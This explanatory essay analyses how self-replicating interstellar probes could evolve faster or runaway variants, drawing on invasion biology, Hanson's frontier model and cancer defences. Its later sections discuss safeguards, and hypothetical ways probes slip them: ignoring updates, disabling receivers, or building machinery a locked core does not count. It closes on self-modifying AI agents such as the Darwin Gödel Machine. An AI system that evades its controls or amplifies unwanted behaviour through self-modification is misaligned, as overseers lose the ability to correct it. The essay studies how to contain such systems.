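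Ordinary selection also acts at a front. Individuals there have plenty of room and food, so those that reproduce fastest become more common even if they travel no farther than the rest.

Chance matters too, because only a few founders start each new settlement. If one of them has a mutation, its descendants can carry it onwards with the front, whether or not it is useful. Biologists call this *gene surfing*. If the first probe into one part of the galaxy had a broken shut-off that didn't affect its speed, most of the probes farther out might inherit the fault. Harmful mutations can spread this way too, as they did in the bacteria that lost fitness while expanding outwards.

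### The speed of a front

In Fisher's model, a population spreading into empty space advances at

speed = 2√(*rD*)

Here *r* is the population's growth rate when it has plenty of room, and *D*, the diffusion coefficient, measures how quickly individuals scatter. In three dimensions, *D* is the average squared distance an individual travels in a generation, divided by six. Doubling either *r* or *D* makes the front about 41 per cent faster.

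If the number of probes doubles every generation and each probe flies 5 light years in a random direction, *r* is 0.69 and *D* is about 4.2, so the front advances 3.4 light years per generation. The formula suits organisms that wander in many small steps, but it can overestimate the speed of probes that make one long flight. If each probe builds ten daughters, it gives 6.2 light years per generation, which is impossible if no probe flies more than 5.

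When probes fly straight outwards to the next empty star, the front's speed is the distance covered per step divided by the time a step takes. The reference case gives 5 light years per 1,000 years, or 0.5 per cent of the speed of light. A variant that builds its daughters in 400 years instead of 500 completes a step in 900 years, so its front moves about 11 per cent faster. Fisher's formula gives the same increase, because shorter generations raise both *r* and *D* per year by 11 per cent.

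The original probes take 10 million years to cross 50,000 light years, half the width of the galaxy's disc, and the variant takes 9 million. When the variant arrives, the originals are still 5,000 light years behind. The table compares this change with others.

| Change to the reference probe | Years per step | Increase in front speed | Time to cover 50,000 light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | – | 10 million years |
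| Skips checks that take 5 years | 995 | 0.5% | 9.95 million years |
| Builds in 400 years | 900 | 11% | 9 million years |
| Flies twice as fast | 750 | 33% | 7.5 million years |
| Flies 10 light years per step | 1,500 | 33% | 7.5 million years |
| Flies at almost the speed of light | 505 | 98% | 5.05 million years |

Skipping the nearest star for one twice as far away speeds up the front as much as doubling the flight speed. A probe with enough fuel could start doing this after a change to one setting in its navigation program.

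### Variants at the front and behind it

During the first settlement of the galaxy, every new probe settles at an empty star, so copying errors arise at or near the front. A faster variant there can spread just by reaching the next star before neighbouring probes do, without having to displace any.

The variant's lineage, with its 400-year building time, would also spread sideways along the front. It must move outwards at 0.5 per cent of the speed of light to keep level with the originals beside it. Its total speed is 0.56 per cent, so by Pythagoras's theorem it can move sideways at about 0.24 per cent. If the front were a long straight line, the variant would extend about 24,000 light years to each side in 10 million years.

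If a variant arose later, when a probe behind the front built its own replacement, all the nearby stars would probably be settled already. The variant would have to fly past them to benefit from its speed. If it started 100 light years behind the front and flew non-stop at 1 per cent of the speed of light, it would catch up after 20,000 years. By then it would have travelled 200 light years, 40 times the length of the reference probe's normal flight.

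### Cane toads in Australia

The best-studied natural example is the cane toad, which people brought from Hawai'i to north-eastern Australia in 1935 to control insect pests. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* (Shine, Alford and colleagues, 2021) reports that the toads' north-western front accelerated from less than 15 kilometres a year to more than 50. The paper combines 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads and finds that average daily movement rose from about 20 metres to 200 as the toads crossed tropical Australia.

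Toads seem to have first stopped returning to the same shelter each day, and later begun to travel farther each night. Toads in the native range can also move fast, but only some do, and only some of the time. A fleet might speed up similarly, by regularly using an ability that every probe already had.

Part of the difference in movement between toads from the front and toads from long-settled areas is heritable. *The accelerating anuran* reports that the two groups moved differently even when raised in captivity under the same conditions. The changes in their bodies are harder to interpret. According to *It is lonely at the front*, the toads' legs became shorter relative to their bodies as the invasion advanced, then longer again in populations at the very front.

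Shine, Brown and Phillips thought spatial sorting was probably at work, because the fastest toads suffered spinal injuries and died at higher rates. But they could not rule out ordinary selection, because nobody had measured how a toad's speed affected how many offspring it had in its lifetime.

Toads have not sped up everywhere. On Hawai'i, where dry ground breaks up the habitat, they remain fairly sedentary. The southward front in eastern Australia has advanced by less than 10 kilometres a year, probably because the nights are too cold. *Spatial ecology of the invasive Asian common toad in Madagascar* reports that radio-tracking 91 toads of another invasive species revealed no sign of spatial sorting.

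### Experiments that prevented evolution

Researchers can't rerun a wild invasion without evolution to see how fast it would have gone, but they can come close in the laboratory by repeatedly shuffling the individuals so that fast ones don't accumulate at the front.

In *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, Ochocki and Miller (2017) let bean beetles spread along rows of connected dishes containing black-eyed peas. In nine populations, the beetles bred wherever they ended up. In nine others, the researchers shuffled the beetles after each round of movement, keeping the number of males and females in each dish the same. After ten generations, the unshuffled populations had spread 8.9 per cent farther on average. Their speeds also varied 41 times as much, and the two slowest populations were unshuffled. The beetles at their fronts had evolved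 to travel farther but not to reproduce faster.

Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017), in *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, used the same method with 60 rows of flour beetles. After eight generations, the unshuffled populations were spreading 6 per cent faster than the shuffled ones, but growth rates at their fronts were 9.9 per cent lower, possibly because harmful mutations had built up there. Using the changes in movement and growth in Fisher's formula, the researchers predicted an increase in speed of at most 13 per cent.

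Probes have more in common with the thale cress studied in *Rapid evolution accelerates plant population spread in fragmented experimental landscapes* (Williams, Kendall and Levine, 2016). Thale cress almost always fertilises itself, so the 14 strains in the experiment behaved like separate clones. To keep some populations from evolving, the researchers replaced each generation's seedlings with plants drawn at random from the original mixture of strains.

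| Experiment | Generations | Effect of evolution on spread | Effect on variation between populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochocki and Miller, bean beetles | 10 | 8.9% farther | 41 times as much |
| Weiss-Lehman and colleagues, flour beetles | 8 | 6% faster | Almost doubled |
| Williams and colleagues, plants in continuous habitat | 6 | 11% farther | Reduced |
| Williams and colleagues, plants with the widest gaps | 6 | Three times as far | Reduced |

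The 11 per cent increase could be due to chance (*P* = 0.06). The effect was much clearer across the widest gaps, which were 12 times the average distance a seed travelled. Something similar might happen where stars are unusually far apart. Probes with a range of 5 light years could not cross a wider gap, so only a variant that could fly farther would reach the stars beyond it.

Ochocki and Miller suggest that evolution made the plants' spread more predictable because the plants reproduced without mixing their genes, so the fastest strain dominated the front each time. A fleet with several types of probe might also spread predictably.

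### Hanson's frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argues that competition would select interstellar colonists for speed. In his model, colonists launch "seeds" towards "oases", which are places with resources, such as stars. He assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so the first to land keeps it. He also assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, and that colonies are free to act on them. If expansion continues for long enough, the leading edge will consist of the colonists who can sustain the highest average speed.

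The colonists at the edge choose how far their seeds fly, how fast and how tough to make them, and when to launch. If *x* is the distance between one colony and the next and *T* is the time between their foundings, selection favours the choices that maximise *x*/*T*, provided each colony founds at least one successor on average.

Hanson shows that, at a stable edge, each colony founds exactly one successor. Suppose one seed in 1,000 survives the journey, and a new colony has the resources to launch one seed but doubles those resources every ten years. After 100 years, it can launch about 1,000 seeds, enough for one to survive. If it waits another ten years, it will found two successors, but both will start ten years later. Colonies at the edge therefore spread as fast as they can, without growing in number.

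Tougher seeds also have a huge advantage at the edge. If the risk per light year is constant and one ordinary seed in a trillion survives, halving that risk raises survival to one in a million, and halving it again raises survival to one in a thousand.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks. Colonists in a hurry would take whatever supported rapid growth and ignore resources that were slow to extract. Selection for speed therefore doesn't necessarily produce probes that consume everything. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks during experimental range expansions* (Fronhofer and Altermatt, 2015) reports a comparable trade-off in laboratory populations, which evolved to disperse more but forage less intensively at the edge of their range.

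### Would there be anything to sort?

Hanson's argument depends on variation among the colonists. He assumes that selection has already finished acting on that variation, and works out which behaviour would then be stable. He doesn't calculate how long the variation would take to arise.

The laboratory experiments don't show how quickly new variation would arise either. Ochocki and Miller crossed ten inbred lines of beetles to make their starting population, and Williams and colleagues began with 14 strains of plant. In all three experiments, the changes probably came from genetic differences present at the start, which a fleet built from one blueprint would lack.

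Suppose 100 bits of the reference blueprint control settings such as the length of each flight, and changing any one of them makes the front faster. At 10^-17 errors per bit, the expected number of these changes in the whole fleet is 10^11 × 100 × 10^-17, or 0.0001. It reaches one at an error rate of 10^-13. With 11 scrubbed copies and independent errors, the expected number is about 5 × 10^-17. An error that disabled a slow inspection would be more likely if a change to any of a million bits could cause it, but a variant that saved five years per step would be only 250 light years ahead after travelling 50,000 light years.

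Error correction can therefore prevent spatial sorting by removing the variation that sorting needs, as long as the remaining faults are rare and independent. It can't prevent sorting if colonies deliberately adopt different designs. In Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour. A shared blueprint that no colony could change would provide much of that coordination from the start.

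### Limits on the race

A front can't accelerate forever. *Front propagation of a sexual population with evolution of dispersion* (2021) discusses models in which the front keeps speeding up because the ability to disperse can evolve without limit. In one, the distance covered grows as time to the power 5/4, so doubling the time multiplies the distance by about 2.4. Probes can't fly faster than light, and long before they approached that speed, faster flight would bring little benefit unless they also built faster or stopped less often. If they stop to build for 500 years every 5 light years, going from 1% of the speed of light to almost the speed of light only doubles the speed of the front.

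Longer flights also make building time less important. If probes flew 100 light years at a time at 1 per cent of the speed of light, each step would take 10,500 years, and building 100 years faster would speed up the front by only 1 per cent. The variant would reach 50,000 light years about 50,000 years early instead of a million. New variants would also have only 500 generations in which to arise and compete, compared with 10,000. Launching directly from home to most targets would leave almost no front.

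Fast variants may dominate a settlement front without keeping the territory they reach first, as research on cane toads suggests. Lindström, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Rapid shifts in dispersal behavior on an expanding range edge*, tracked toads at one site for eight years after the front arrived. According to *Cane toad pioneers speed up invasions* (2013), the first arrivals travelled more than twice as far in a year as toads at the same site a few years later.

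Hanson acknowledges that slower waves of colonists could follow the first and live on what it left. If a second wave started from the same place and moved at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, it would have reached about half the volume the first had reached (0.79^3). The original probes, at 90 per cent of the variant's speed, would have reached 73 per cent of the variant's volume. They could test the blueprints of any variants they found and try to dismantle the faulty ones.

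Pursuers are also faster, because they don't have to stop and build. The variant's front advances at 0.56 per cent of the speed of light, so a probe flying non-stop at 1 per cent could make up a 10-light-year lead in about 2,250 years. If the lead had grown to 5,000 light years, the chase would take 1.1 million years and cover more than 11,000 light years, and the variant would by then have settled a vast number of stars behind its front.

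## How bodies suppress evolution among their own cells

A human body consists of trillions of cells that carry almost the same DNA. When a cell divides, it can pass copying errors to its descendants, and some of these errors make cells multiply faster than the body needs. This is how cancer begins, and probe designers would face a similar problem with runaway variants. Bodies control cancer without accurate copying. *Somatic mutation rates scale with lifespan across mammals* (Cagan, Baez-Ortega and colleagues, 2022) reports that a cell in the lining of the human colon gains about 47 single-letter mutations a year, or roughly 3,800 in 80 years. Most people still live for decades without cancer, because bodies limit what mutant cells can do.

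### Cancer as evolution

Most cells in a body, such as skin cells, leave no descendants after the body dies, but its eggs or sperm carry the same genes onwards. The review *Cancer* describes cancer cells as cheaters, which take the benefits of living in a group without contributing their share. According to *Principles of cooperation across systems*, cancer cells cheat in five ways: they divide when they shouldn't, fail to die when they should, stop doing their specialised work, take too many resources and damage their surroundings.

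Selection therefore favours the cells that multiply fastest within a body, but it also favours bodies whose cells cooperate, because an animal that dies young of cancer leaves fewer offspring.

### One change or five

A single mutation rarely turns a cell cancerous. In the multi-stage model, a cell must undergo *k* separate changes. If each change has a small, constant rate, the number of new cancers per year at age *t* is approximately

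*X* × *u*₁ × *u*₂ × … × *u*ₖ × *t*^(*k* − 1)/(*k* − 1)!

Here *X* is the number of cells at risk and each *u* is the yearly rate of one change. The exponent of *t* is *k* − 1 because a cell needs time to collect all but the last change. With seven changes, doubling a person's age multiplies the rate by 2^6, or 64.

*The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis* (Armitage and Doll, 1954) compared the model with deaths in England and Wales at ages 25 to 74. Deaths from cancers of the stomach, colon, pancreas and other digestive organs rose roughly as age to the power of 5 to 6.5, which fits six or seven changes. Lung and breast cancer didn't fit, perhaps because smoking habits and hormone levels change over time. Armitage and Doll warned that fewer changes could produce the same curve if their rates rose with age, and that deaths from some other diseases, such as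 coronary thrombosis, rise similarly with age.

The same reasoning applies to a probe that becomes a runaway variant only after *k* safeguards fail. As in the earlier example with two safeguards, suppose that each has a one in a million chance of failing per copying event and that nothing restores it, so a line of descent has a 2 per cent chance of losing any particular one over 20,000 generations. Any of the *k* safeguards can fail last, so the expected number of new runaway variants among *N* copying events is at most

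*N* × *k* × *u* × (*nu*)^(*k* − 1)

where *n* is the number of generations in the longest line. For the reference fleet:

- If *k* = 1, the expected number is 10^11 × 10^-6, or 100,000.
- If *k* = 5, it is 10^11 × 5 × 10^-6 × 0.02^4, or 0.08.

If the safeguards had to fail in a fixed order, as Armitage and Doll's model assumes, the second figure would be 120 times smaller.

Selection can remove much of this protection. *A generalized theory of age-dependent carcinogenesis* points out that Armitage and Doll did not know how selection among groups of mutant cells would affect the probabilities. If one mutation lets a cell multiply into a million cells, the next mutation has a million chances to occur. Suppose probes that had lost one safeguard replicated faster and took over the fleet early on. Only four more safeguards would then have to fail, and the expected number of runaway variants would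 rise from 0.08 to about 3.

*Lack of Correlation between Stem-Cell Proliferation and Radiation- or Smoking-Associated Cancer Risk* argues that a body would be too prone to cancer if it had a tissue whose cells divide often and need only one mutation to become cancerous. Probe designers should likewise put the largest number of independent safeguards on the machines that build the most replicators.

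### Defences and their counterparts in probes

The table lists seven defences that bodies use against cancer. Only one of them depends on contact between probes at different stars.

| Defence in a body | Counterpart for probes | Contact between probes |
|---|---|---|
| DNA repair | Error-correcting codes and scrubbing | Not needed |
| Cell suicide after damage | A factory that disables itself after failing a test | Not needed |
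| Limits on division | A counter that limits generations | Not needed |
| Stem-cell hierarchies | A few replicating probes that build many non-replicating ones | Only between parent and daughter |
| Tissue structure | Too little fuel to leave an assigned region | Not needed |
| Immune removal | Inspectors that dismantle faulty probes | Essential |
| Single-cell start | One tested blueprint for each new region | Only if the blueprint comes from another star |

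**Cell suicide.** The gene TP53 helps damaged cells to stop dividing or kill themselves. Humans have one such gene, and elephants have about 20 extra copies. *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* reports that after DNA damage, elephant cells kill themselves more often than human cells do. Cells from people born with a defect in one of their two copies of TP53 do so even less often. In experiments described in *How elephants beat cancer*, mouse cells became more sensitive to damage when given some of the elephants' extra genes. It was not clear whether the extra genes had drawbacks.

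For probes, the drawback would be false alarms. If these disabled one new probe in 100, a fleet that would otherwise double each generation would still grow by a factor of 1.98. However, a variant that ignored the alarm would grow about 1 per cent faster per generation, so designers would need to protect the mechanism from mutation.

**Limits on division.** *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025) notes that rodents weighing more than 10 kg suppress telomerase, the enzyme that would let their body cells keep dividing. A limit on divisions helps only if it is low. Even the human limit of about 50 could let one cell become 10^15, about 30 times as many as a body contains. A limit on probes in the reference case would have to allow 20,000 generations, which would hardly restrain a runaway variant.

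**Stem-cell hierarchies** let bodies make huge numbers of cells without long chains of copying. In *Hierarchical tissue organization as a general mechanism*, Derényi and Szöllősi (2017) consider a 10-square-millimetre patch of skin that one stem cell maintains for 80 years. The patch sheds its top layer daily, so it needs about 3 × 10^8 cells over that time. If the stem cell produced each of them directly, the last would come after 300 million successive divisions.

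Instead, the stem cell divides rarely. Its daughters divide somewhat more often, and the rate keeps rising over several levels until the last, where cells never divide and soon fall off. In the best arrangement, no cell is more than log2(*N*) + 2 divisions from the start, where *N* is the number of cells produced. For the patch of skin, that is about 30 divisions. Once the tissue has developed, the stem cell itself divides only 1.4 times on average. *A deterministic model for the occurrence and dynamics of multiple mutations* adds that mutations in the later levels usually disappear, because the body sheds the cells that carry them.

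Tissue structure can limit how far a mutant cell spreads. The lining of the colon is divided into tiny pockets called crypts, and the cells of each crypt usually descend from one stem cell. A mutant can take over its own crypt without reaching the rest of the colon. Probes are much farther apart than crypts, but an ordinary replicating probe is built to travel those distances. Limiting its fuel would confine it only if it couldn't make more fuel.

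Immune cells can destroy abnormal cells they meet. An inspector probe would have to travel much farther. If a probe began building faulty daughters, the news would take five years to reach a neighbour 5 light years away, and an inspector sent from there would take another 500 years to arrive. Building the daughters takes 500 years, so they could leave five years before the inspector arrived.

Even a body of quadrillions of cells grows from one fertilised egg (Vincze, Colchero and colleagues, 2021, *Cancer risk across mammals*). All its cells therefore start with the same DNA, and any cheaters have to arise anew in each body. Only mutations in the germ line, the cells that lead to eggs and sperm, can pass to offspring. Cagan and colleagues report that mutation rates in other human cells are 10 to 20 times higher than in the germ line.

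In the reference case, every probe can have descendants, so the whole fleet acts as a germ line. Probes that can't replicate would be more like skin cells. Starting each region from a single tested blueprint would keep out faults that arose elsewhere, but if the test missed a fault, the whole region would inherit it.

### Do larger animals get more cancer?

The epidemiologist Richard Peto observed that humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, but don't have a much higher risk of cancer. Biologists call this *Peto's paradox*, because if every cell carried the same risk, large, long-lived animals should get far more cancer than small ones. *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* (Vincent Lynch, 2025) gives a simplified formula in which risk is proportional to body size and to the sixth power of lifespan.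 By that formula, a human's risk should be 1,000 × 30^6, or more than 700 billion, times a mouse's.

Long-lived mammals limit evolution among their cells partly by mutating more slowly. Cagan and colleagues sequenced DNA from colon or intestinal crypts in 16 mammal species. Mice gained 796 mutations a year, compared with 47 in humans, but the total at the end of life differed only about threefold across the species. The mutation rate followed lifespan rather than size. Giraffes and naked mole-rats live about equally long and have similar rates, although a giraffe weighs 23,000 times as much, so large animals probably need other defences too. Lifetime totals may not be so similar in every tissue. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* cites a study in which human blood stem cells had many more mutations by the end of life than those of mice.

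Researchers disagree about whether larger species get more cancer. Vincze and colleagues used zoo records of 191 mammal species and found that the risk of dying from cancer hardly depended on body mass. *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025) examined 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species and found that cancer was more common in heavier species. For malignant tumours, however, the link appeared only after the researchers adjusted for length of pregnancy.

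Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, analysed 263 of these species with a different statistical model. They found more cancer in larger species among amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and rejected the paradox. They also concluded that birds and mammals whose ancestors changed size rapidly had less cancer than expected. They estimated that an Asian elephant's cancer risk is typical of an animal a tenth of its size.

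Compton, Vincze and colleagues replied in *Paradoxical indeed* (2025) that Peto had never claimed cancer does not increase with body size, only that it increases far less than the number of cells would imply. In a 2026 letter, *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology*, Compton, Boddy and colleagues called Butler's statistical model deeply flawed. They reanalysed the data and found no link between rapid changes in body size and malignant cancer.

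Dujon and colleagues concluded that the records could neither confirm nor refute the paradox. In their own analysis, malignant tumours were more common in larger mammals, but deaths from cancer were slightly less common. The number of animals examined per species strongly affected the results, and zoo animals may not represent wild ones.

Both sides accept that any increase is much smaller than the simple formula predicts. A larger system that does more copying therefore doesn't necessarily produce proportionally more runaway lineages if it has stronger defences.

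### Cancers that escaped their bodies

A cancer normally dies with the body in which it arose, but a few have survived because their living cells spread to other animals. One spreads among dogs during mating and descends from a single dog that lived thousands of years ago. Tasmanian devils pass on two facial cancers by biting one another, and some cancers of clams and mussels spread through seawater. In each case, the tumour's DNA matches the DNA of tumours in other animals, not that of its host.

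These cancers also survive many mutations. In 2014, Elizabeth Murchison and her colleagues reported nearly two million mutations in the dog cancer, which still spreads around the world. This is further evidence that designers couldn't count on accumulated mutations to stop a runaway lineage of probes.

Transmissible cancers are rare partly because a cancer cell needs a way into another animal and must then survive that animal's immune system. A runaway probe would have neither problem, because travelling to new stars is part of its normal work and an empty star system has no defences.

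### Where the comparison fails

Bodies are weaker evidence for long-term containment than Peto's paradox might suggest. Their defences have to work for only one lifetime, while a line of probes in the reference case lasts 20 million years. Selection for those defences also weakens in old age, when animals have fewer offspring still to come. And evolution improved the defences over hundreds of millions of years by eliminating bodies in which they failed. The designers of a probe fleet could run simulations, but they couldn't launch a million fleets and keep the best design.

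Cells also take few resources to make and are close together, so a body can kill a suspect cell and replace it within days. Replacing a probe from a neighbouring star would take about 1,000 years.

Probes could copy their blueprints far more accurately than cells copy DNA. Bodies constantly have to stop mutant cells from spreading, but a fleet whose probes each carry 11 regularly checked and corrected copies of the blueprint would probably need to stop mutants only if a shared fault got past its error correction. The most useful biological defences for probes are those that work inside each probe or determine which probes may replicate.

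### Copying from a protected master

A fleet could copy the stem-cell hierarchy. The first probe could found a network of about 10,000 hubs, spaced 1,000 light years apart across the galaxy's disc. Each hub would build 1,000 factories for its own region, and each factory would build 10,000 explorers that can't replicate, for a total of 10^11 explorers. The longest line of descent would have about 100 hubs, one factory and one explorer, or about 102 generations instead of 20,000.

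Each hub keeps a master blueprint and gives copies to its factories and to new hubs. Factories never send blueprints back, so a fault in a factory can reach only its explorers. A hub has an advantage over a stem cell because it can read its master any number of times without replacing it, whereas a stem cell has to copy its own DNA whenever it divides.

The table uses the earlier formula, with a one in a million chance of losing each safeguard in a copying event.

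| Plan | Generations in the longest line | Expected runaway variants if one safeguard must fail | If five must fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 20,000 | 100,000 | 0.08 |
| Hubs, with explorers able to replicate | 102 | 100,000 | 5 × 10^-11 |
| Hubs, with explorers unable to replicate | 102 | 10 | 5 × 10^-15 |

Shorter lines of descent make no difference if one failure is enough, because the number of copies stays the same. They help a lot if five safeguards must fail, because a lineage has much less time to lose the first four. Shorter lines also make a limit on generations more useful, since designers could set it at 102.

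This benefit assumes that safeguards fail during copying. Cagan and colleagues note that mutation rates in human tissues do not depend mainly on how often cells divide, and a probe's memory also deteriorates between copies. Hubs flying at 1 per cent of the speed of light would still take about 10 million years to cross the disc, half the time in the reference case. If safeguards failed at a constant rate per year, halving the time would make the loss of four of the five only 16 times less likely. Hubs would therefore have to check and repair their safeguards during flight.

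A fault in a hub's master would be more serious than one in an ordinary probe, because it could spread to 10 million stars and to every hub founded from that hub. But because there would be only 10,000 hubs, designers could give each one more copies of the blueprint and more verifiers than they could give each of 10^11 probes.

The main difficulty is that each hub would have to survive a 100,000-year flight, 200 times as long as in the reference case. Placing hubs 100 light years apart would cut this to 10,000 years but lengthen the longest line to about 1,000 generations. With that spacing, if the explorers could replicate, the expected number of variants with five failed safeguards would be about 5 × 10^-7, still far below the reference fleet's 0.08.

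## Heritable change under perfect copying

In the hub plan, every factory in a region starts with the same tested blueprint. But the factories would mine different asteroids, and a method that suits one may waste time at another. A probe could adjust its factory to the local ore, learn a better method, install an update from home or redesign itself. If it then copied the altered blueprint perfectly, error correction would preserve the change in all its descendants.

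These changes could be far more frequent than copying errors. If each probe in the reference fleet saved one improvement for its daughters, the fleet would gain 10^11 heritable changes, compared with about a million from copying errors at 10^-17 per bit. The saved changes could also be much larger, because a probe that rewrites a program changes thousands of bits at once. It can also test the result before using it. An all-or-nothing blueprint does not prevent these changes, because a probe that can read its blueprint can also edit the readable version and encode it again.

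### Two colonies with different settings

Suppose two probes settle at different stars. Each has a factory that normally refines its metal three times and takes 500 years to build a daughter. One probe finds clean ore, discovers that refining twice is enough, and cuts its building time to 400 years. The other finds dirty ore and keeps refining three times. Over 2,000 years, the first builds five daughters and the second builds four.

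If each daughter inherits its parent's setting and building time, the average building time falls from 450 years for the two parents to about 444.4 for the nine daughters. In Price's equation, the covariance of fitness with building time is −5.6 years, and the transmission term is zero because every daughter matches its parent. The change in the average therefore comes entirely from selection, without any copying error.

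Now suppose that each daughter starts with the original setting and tests the ore for itself, and that half the new stars have clean ore. Each parent's daughters then average 450 years. The covariance is still −5.6 years, but the transmission term is +5.6, so the average doesn't change. Gardner describes such transmission effects as interfering with selection.

An inherited setting can also be a handicap. If refining twice ruined the bearings at stars with dirty ore and caused two of the faster probe's five daughters to fail, that probe would have three working daughters and the slower probe would have four. Selection would then favour refining three times.

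Learning can change a fleet without any selection. If every probe finds a way to save ten years of building time and teaches it to its daughters, the average building time falls by ten years per generation, even if all the probes in each generation are identical. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?* calls this guided variation when it occurs in human culture, and points out that, unlike selection, it doesn't depend on how much variation a population already has. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, suggests that well-designed features of cultural traditions may owe more to biases in transmission than to selection.

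### What a signature or a fixed core would block

A signature on the whole blueprint blocks any change that home hasn't approved, as long as the verifier works. A less strict option is to sign only a *fixed core*, which might contain the verifier, the shut-off and the limit on daughters. Probes can then alter the rest.

| Source of change | Do daughters inherit it? | What a signature or fixed core blocks | What blocking it costs |
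|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary adjustment | No | Nothing, because the blueprint stays the same | Nothing, but each daughter repeats the tests |
| Inherited settings | Yes | A full signature blocks them; a core can limit their range | Daughters start with settings that may not suit the local ore |
| Learned knowledge | Only if the parent copies its memory | A core can refuse to load it; a signature on the blueprint doesn't cover separate memory | Every daughter has to learn the same lessons |
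| Authorised updates | Yes | Nothing, if home has signed them | Refusing them would leave design mistakes in place |
| Unrestricted redesign | Yes | A full signature blocks it; a core protects only itself | Probes can't solve problems their designers didn't foresee |

Limiting the range of settings restricts what selection can achieve. If the core allows building times only between 400 and 500 years, selection can shorten the fleet's building time to 400 years but no further. Twenty settings with ten permitted values each would still give 10^20 combinations, a billion times the number of probes in the reference fleet. Designers would have to make sure that none of these combinations was dangerous.

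Learned knowledge is harder to restrict, because a signed program may act on unsigned data. For example, a navigation program might steer a probe to whichever asteroids a learned map marks as rich in metal. A mistake in the map could then send the probe to an asteroid its makers had put off limits, even though the program was unchanged.

A core may also fail to control machinery that its designers didn't foresee. For example, it might count the daughters that leave the factory and stop production after ten. A probe that designed a second factory could build an eleventh daughter there without altering the core.

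### Updates that arrive at different times

Signed updates let designers correct mistakes, but an update takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy's disc, which is 100 generations in the reference case. If a home system at one edge issued an update every 1,000 years, about 100 versions would be in use at once, all of them authorised and perfectly copied.

Selection could act on differences between versions. Suppose an update adds five years of inspection to each 1,000-year cycle, so that updated probes replicate about 0.5 per cent more slowly. If both versions competed everywhere, the ratio of old to new probes would grow by a factor of about 1.6 over 100 generations. This change is modest, and the update would eventually reach the remaining probes.

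Probes that never install the update are a greater problem. If a colony turned off its receiver to save power and its daughters inherited that setting, the whole lineage would keep the faster version. Any update that slows replication therefore gives an advantage to probes that miss it.

Designers could require each factory to receive a new signed message from home before it built another daughter. A lineage with its receivers off would then stop replicating, but so would the whole fleet if home stopped transmitting. Probes across the galactic disc would also have to accept messages 100,000 years old. Each update would need a version number so that probes could reject older versions, whose signatures would still be valid.

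### Ellery and Eiben's ban on learning

Ellery and Eiben would prevent learned changes in their lunar machine by fixing the connection strengths in its neural network, a circuit that turns sensor readings into actions. Engineers would train the network in advance, and a 3D printer would then produce it as hardware. Ellery and Eiben have demonstrated the approach with a two-neuron circuit that steers a small robot around obstacles. They would also let the machines receive messages but not send any to one another, so the machines could not pool their computing power.

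They acknowledge that no two printed analogue circuits are exactly alike, so each network needs some adjustment after manufacture, and that the machinery for adjusting it could also let it learn. They consider allowing limited learning, for example by building knowledge into the network beforehand, but doubt that designers could keep full control of it. They think "partial control is no control", and may be worse because it creates an illusion of safety.

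Their warning is reasonable if designers would relax other safeguards because they trusted a partial one. It is too strong as a general rule, because a core that kept building times above 400 years would limit the speed of every variant that followed it, whatever else the probes learned.

A ban on learning would also hamper an interstellar probe more than it would a lunar machine. Engineers on Earth can send a newly trained network to the Moon in seconds, but a probe 50 light years away would wait a century for an answer to an unexpected problem. And probes that could only receive messages couldn't ask their neighbours for a replacement blueprint or take part in hash comparisons.

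### Software that redesigns itself

Programmers have already built software that redesigns itself and passes on the results. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. They ran 80 rounds, each with three steps:

1. The system chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high test scores and few offspring.
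2. The parent studied its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code.
3. The system tested the new agent on programming problems and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

The share of problems the best agent solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on a second test. The language model stayed the same throughout, and the gains came from inherited changes to the code around it, such as a more precise editing tool and a routine that made several attempts and picked the best. When Zhang and colleagues substituted a newer model, the improved agent solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench problems they tried, while the original agent solved 19 per cent. A system can therefore change a great deal while an important part of it stays fixed.

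Selection in this system was very different from what a lineage of probes would face. The researchers set the rules, which the agents could not alter. Having many offspring reduced an agent's chance of becoming a parent again, whereas a probe with many working daughters would become more common. The archive also kept poor performers. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two drops in score. At a settlement front, a lineage with a similar drop in speed could lose the next stars before it improved.

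Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour, but they warn that repeated self-modification could amplify unwanted behaviour if test scores leave out safety. They suggest an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest and halt it. By contrast, *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents rewrite even the procedure that generates improvements. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform.

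*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models possible designs as a branching tree in which each program designs its successors and people decide how much computing power each one receives. Fitness need not rise, because a program can design a less fit successor. But Harris proves that fitness converges on the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself. Perfect copying could give probes that chance, so error correction might help selection settle on the fastest design that redesign could produce. However, the model leaves out communication between machines, and people at home could not allocate resources within a distant fleet as they do in the model.

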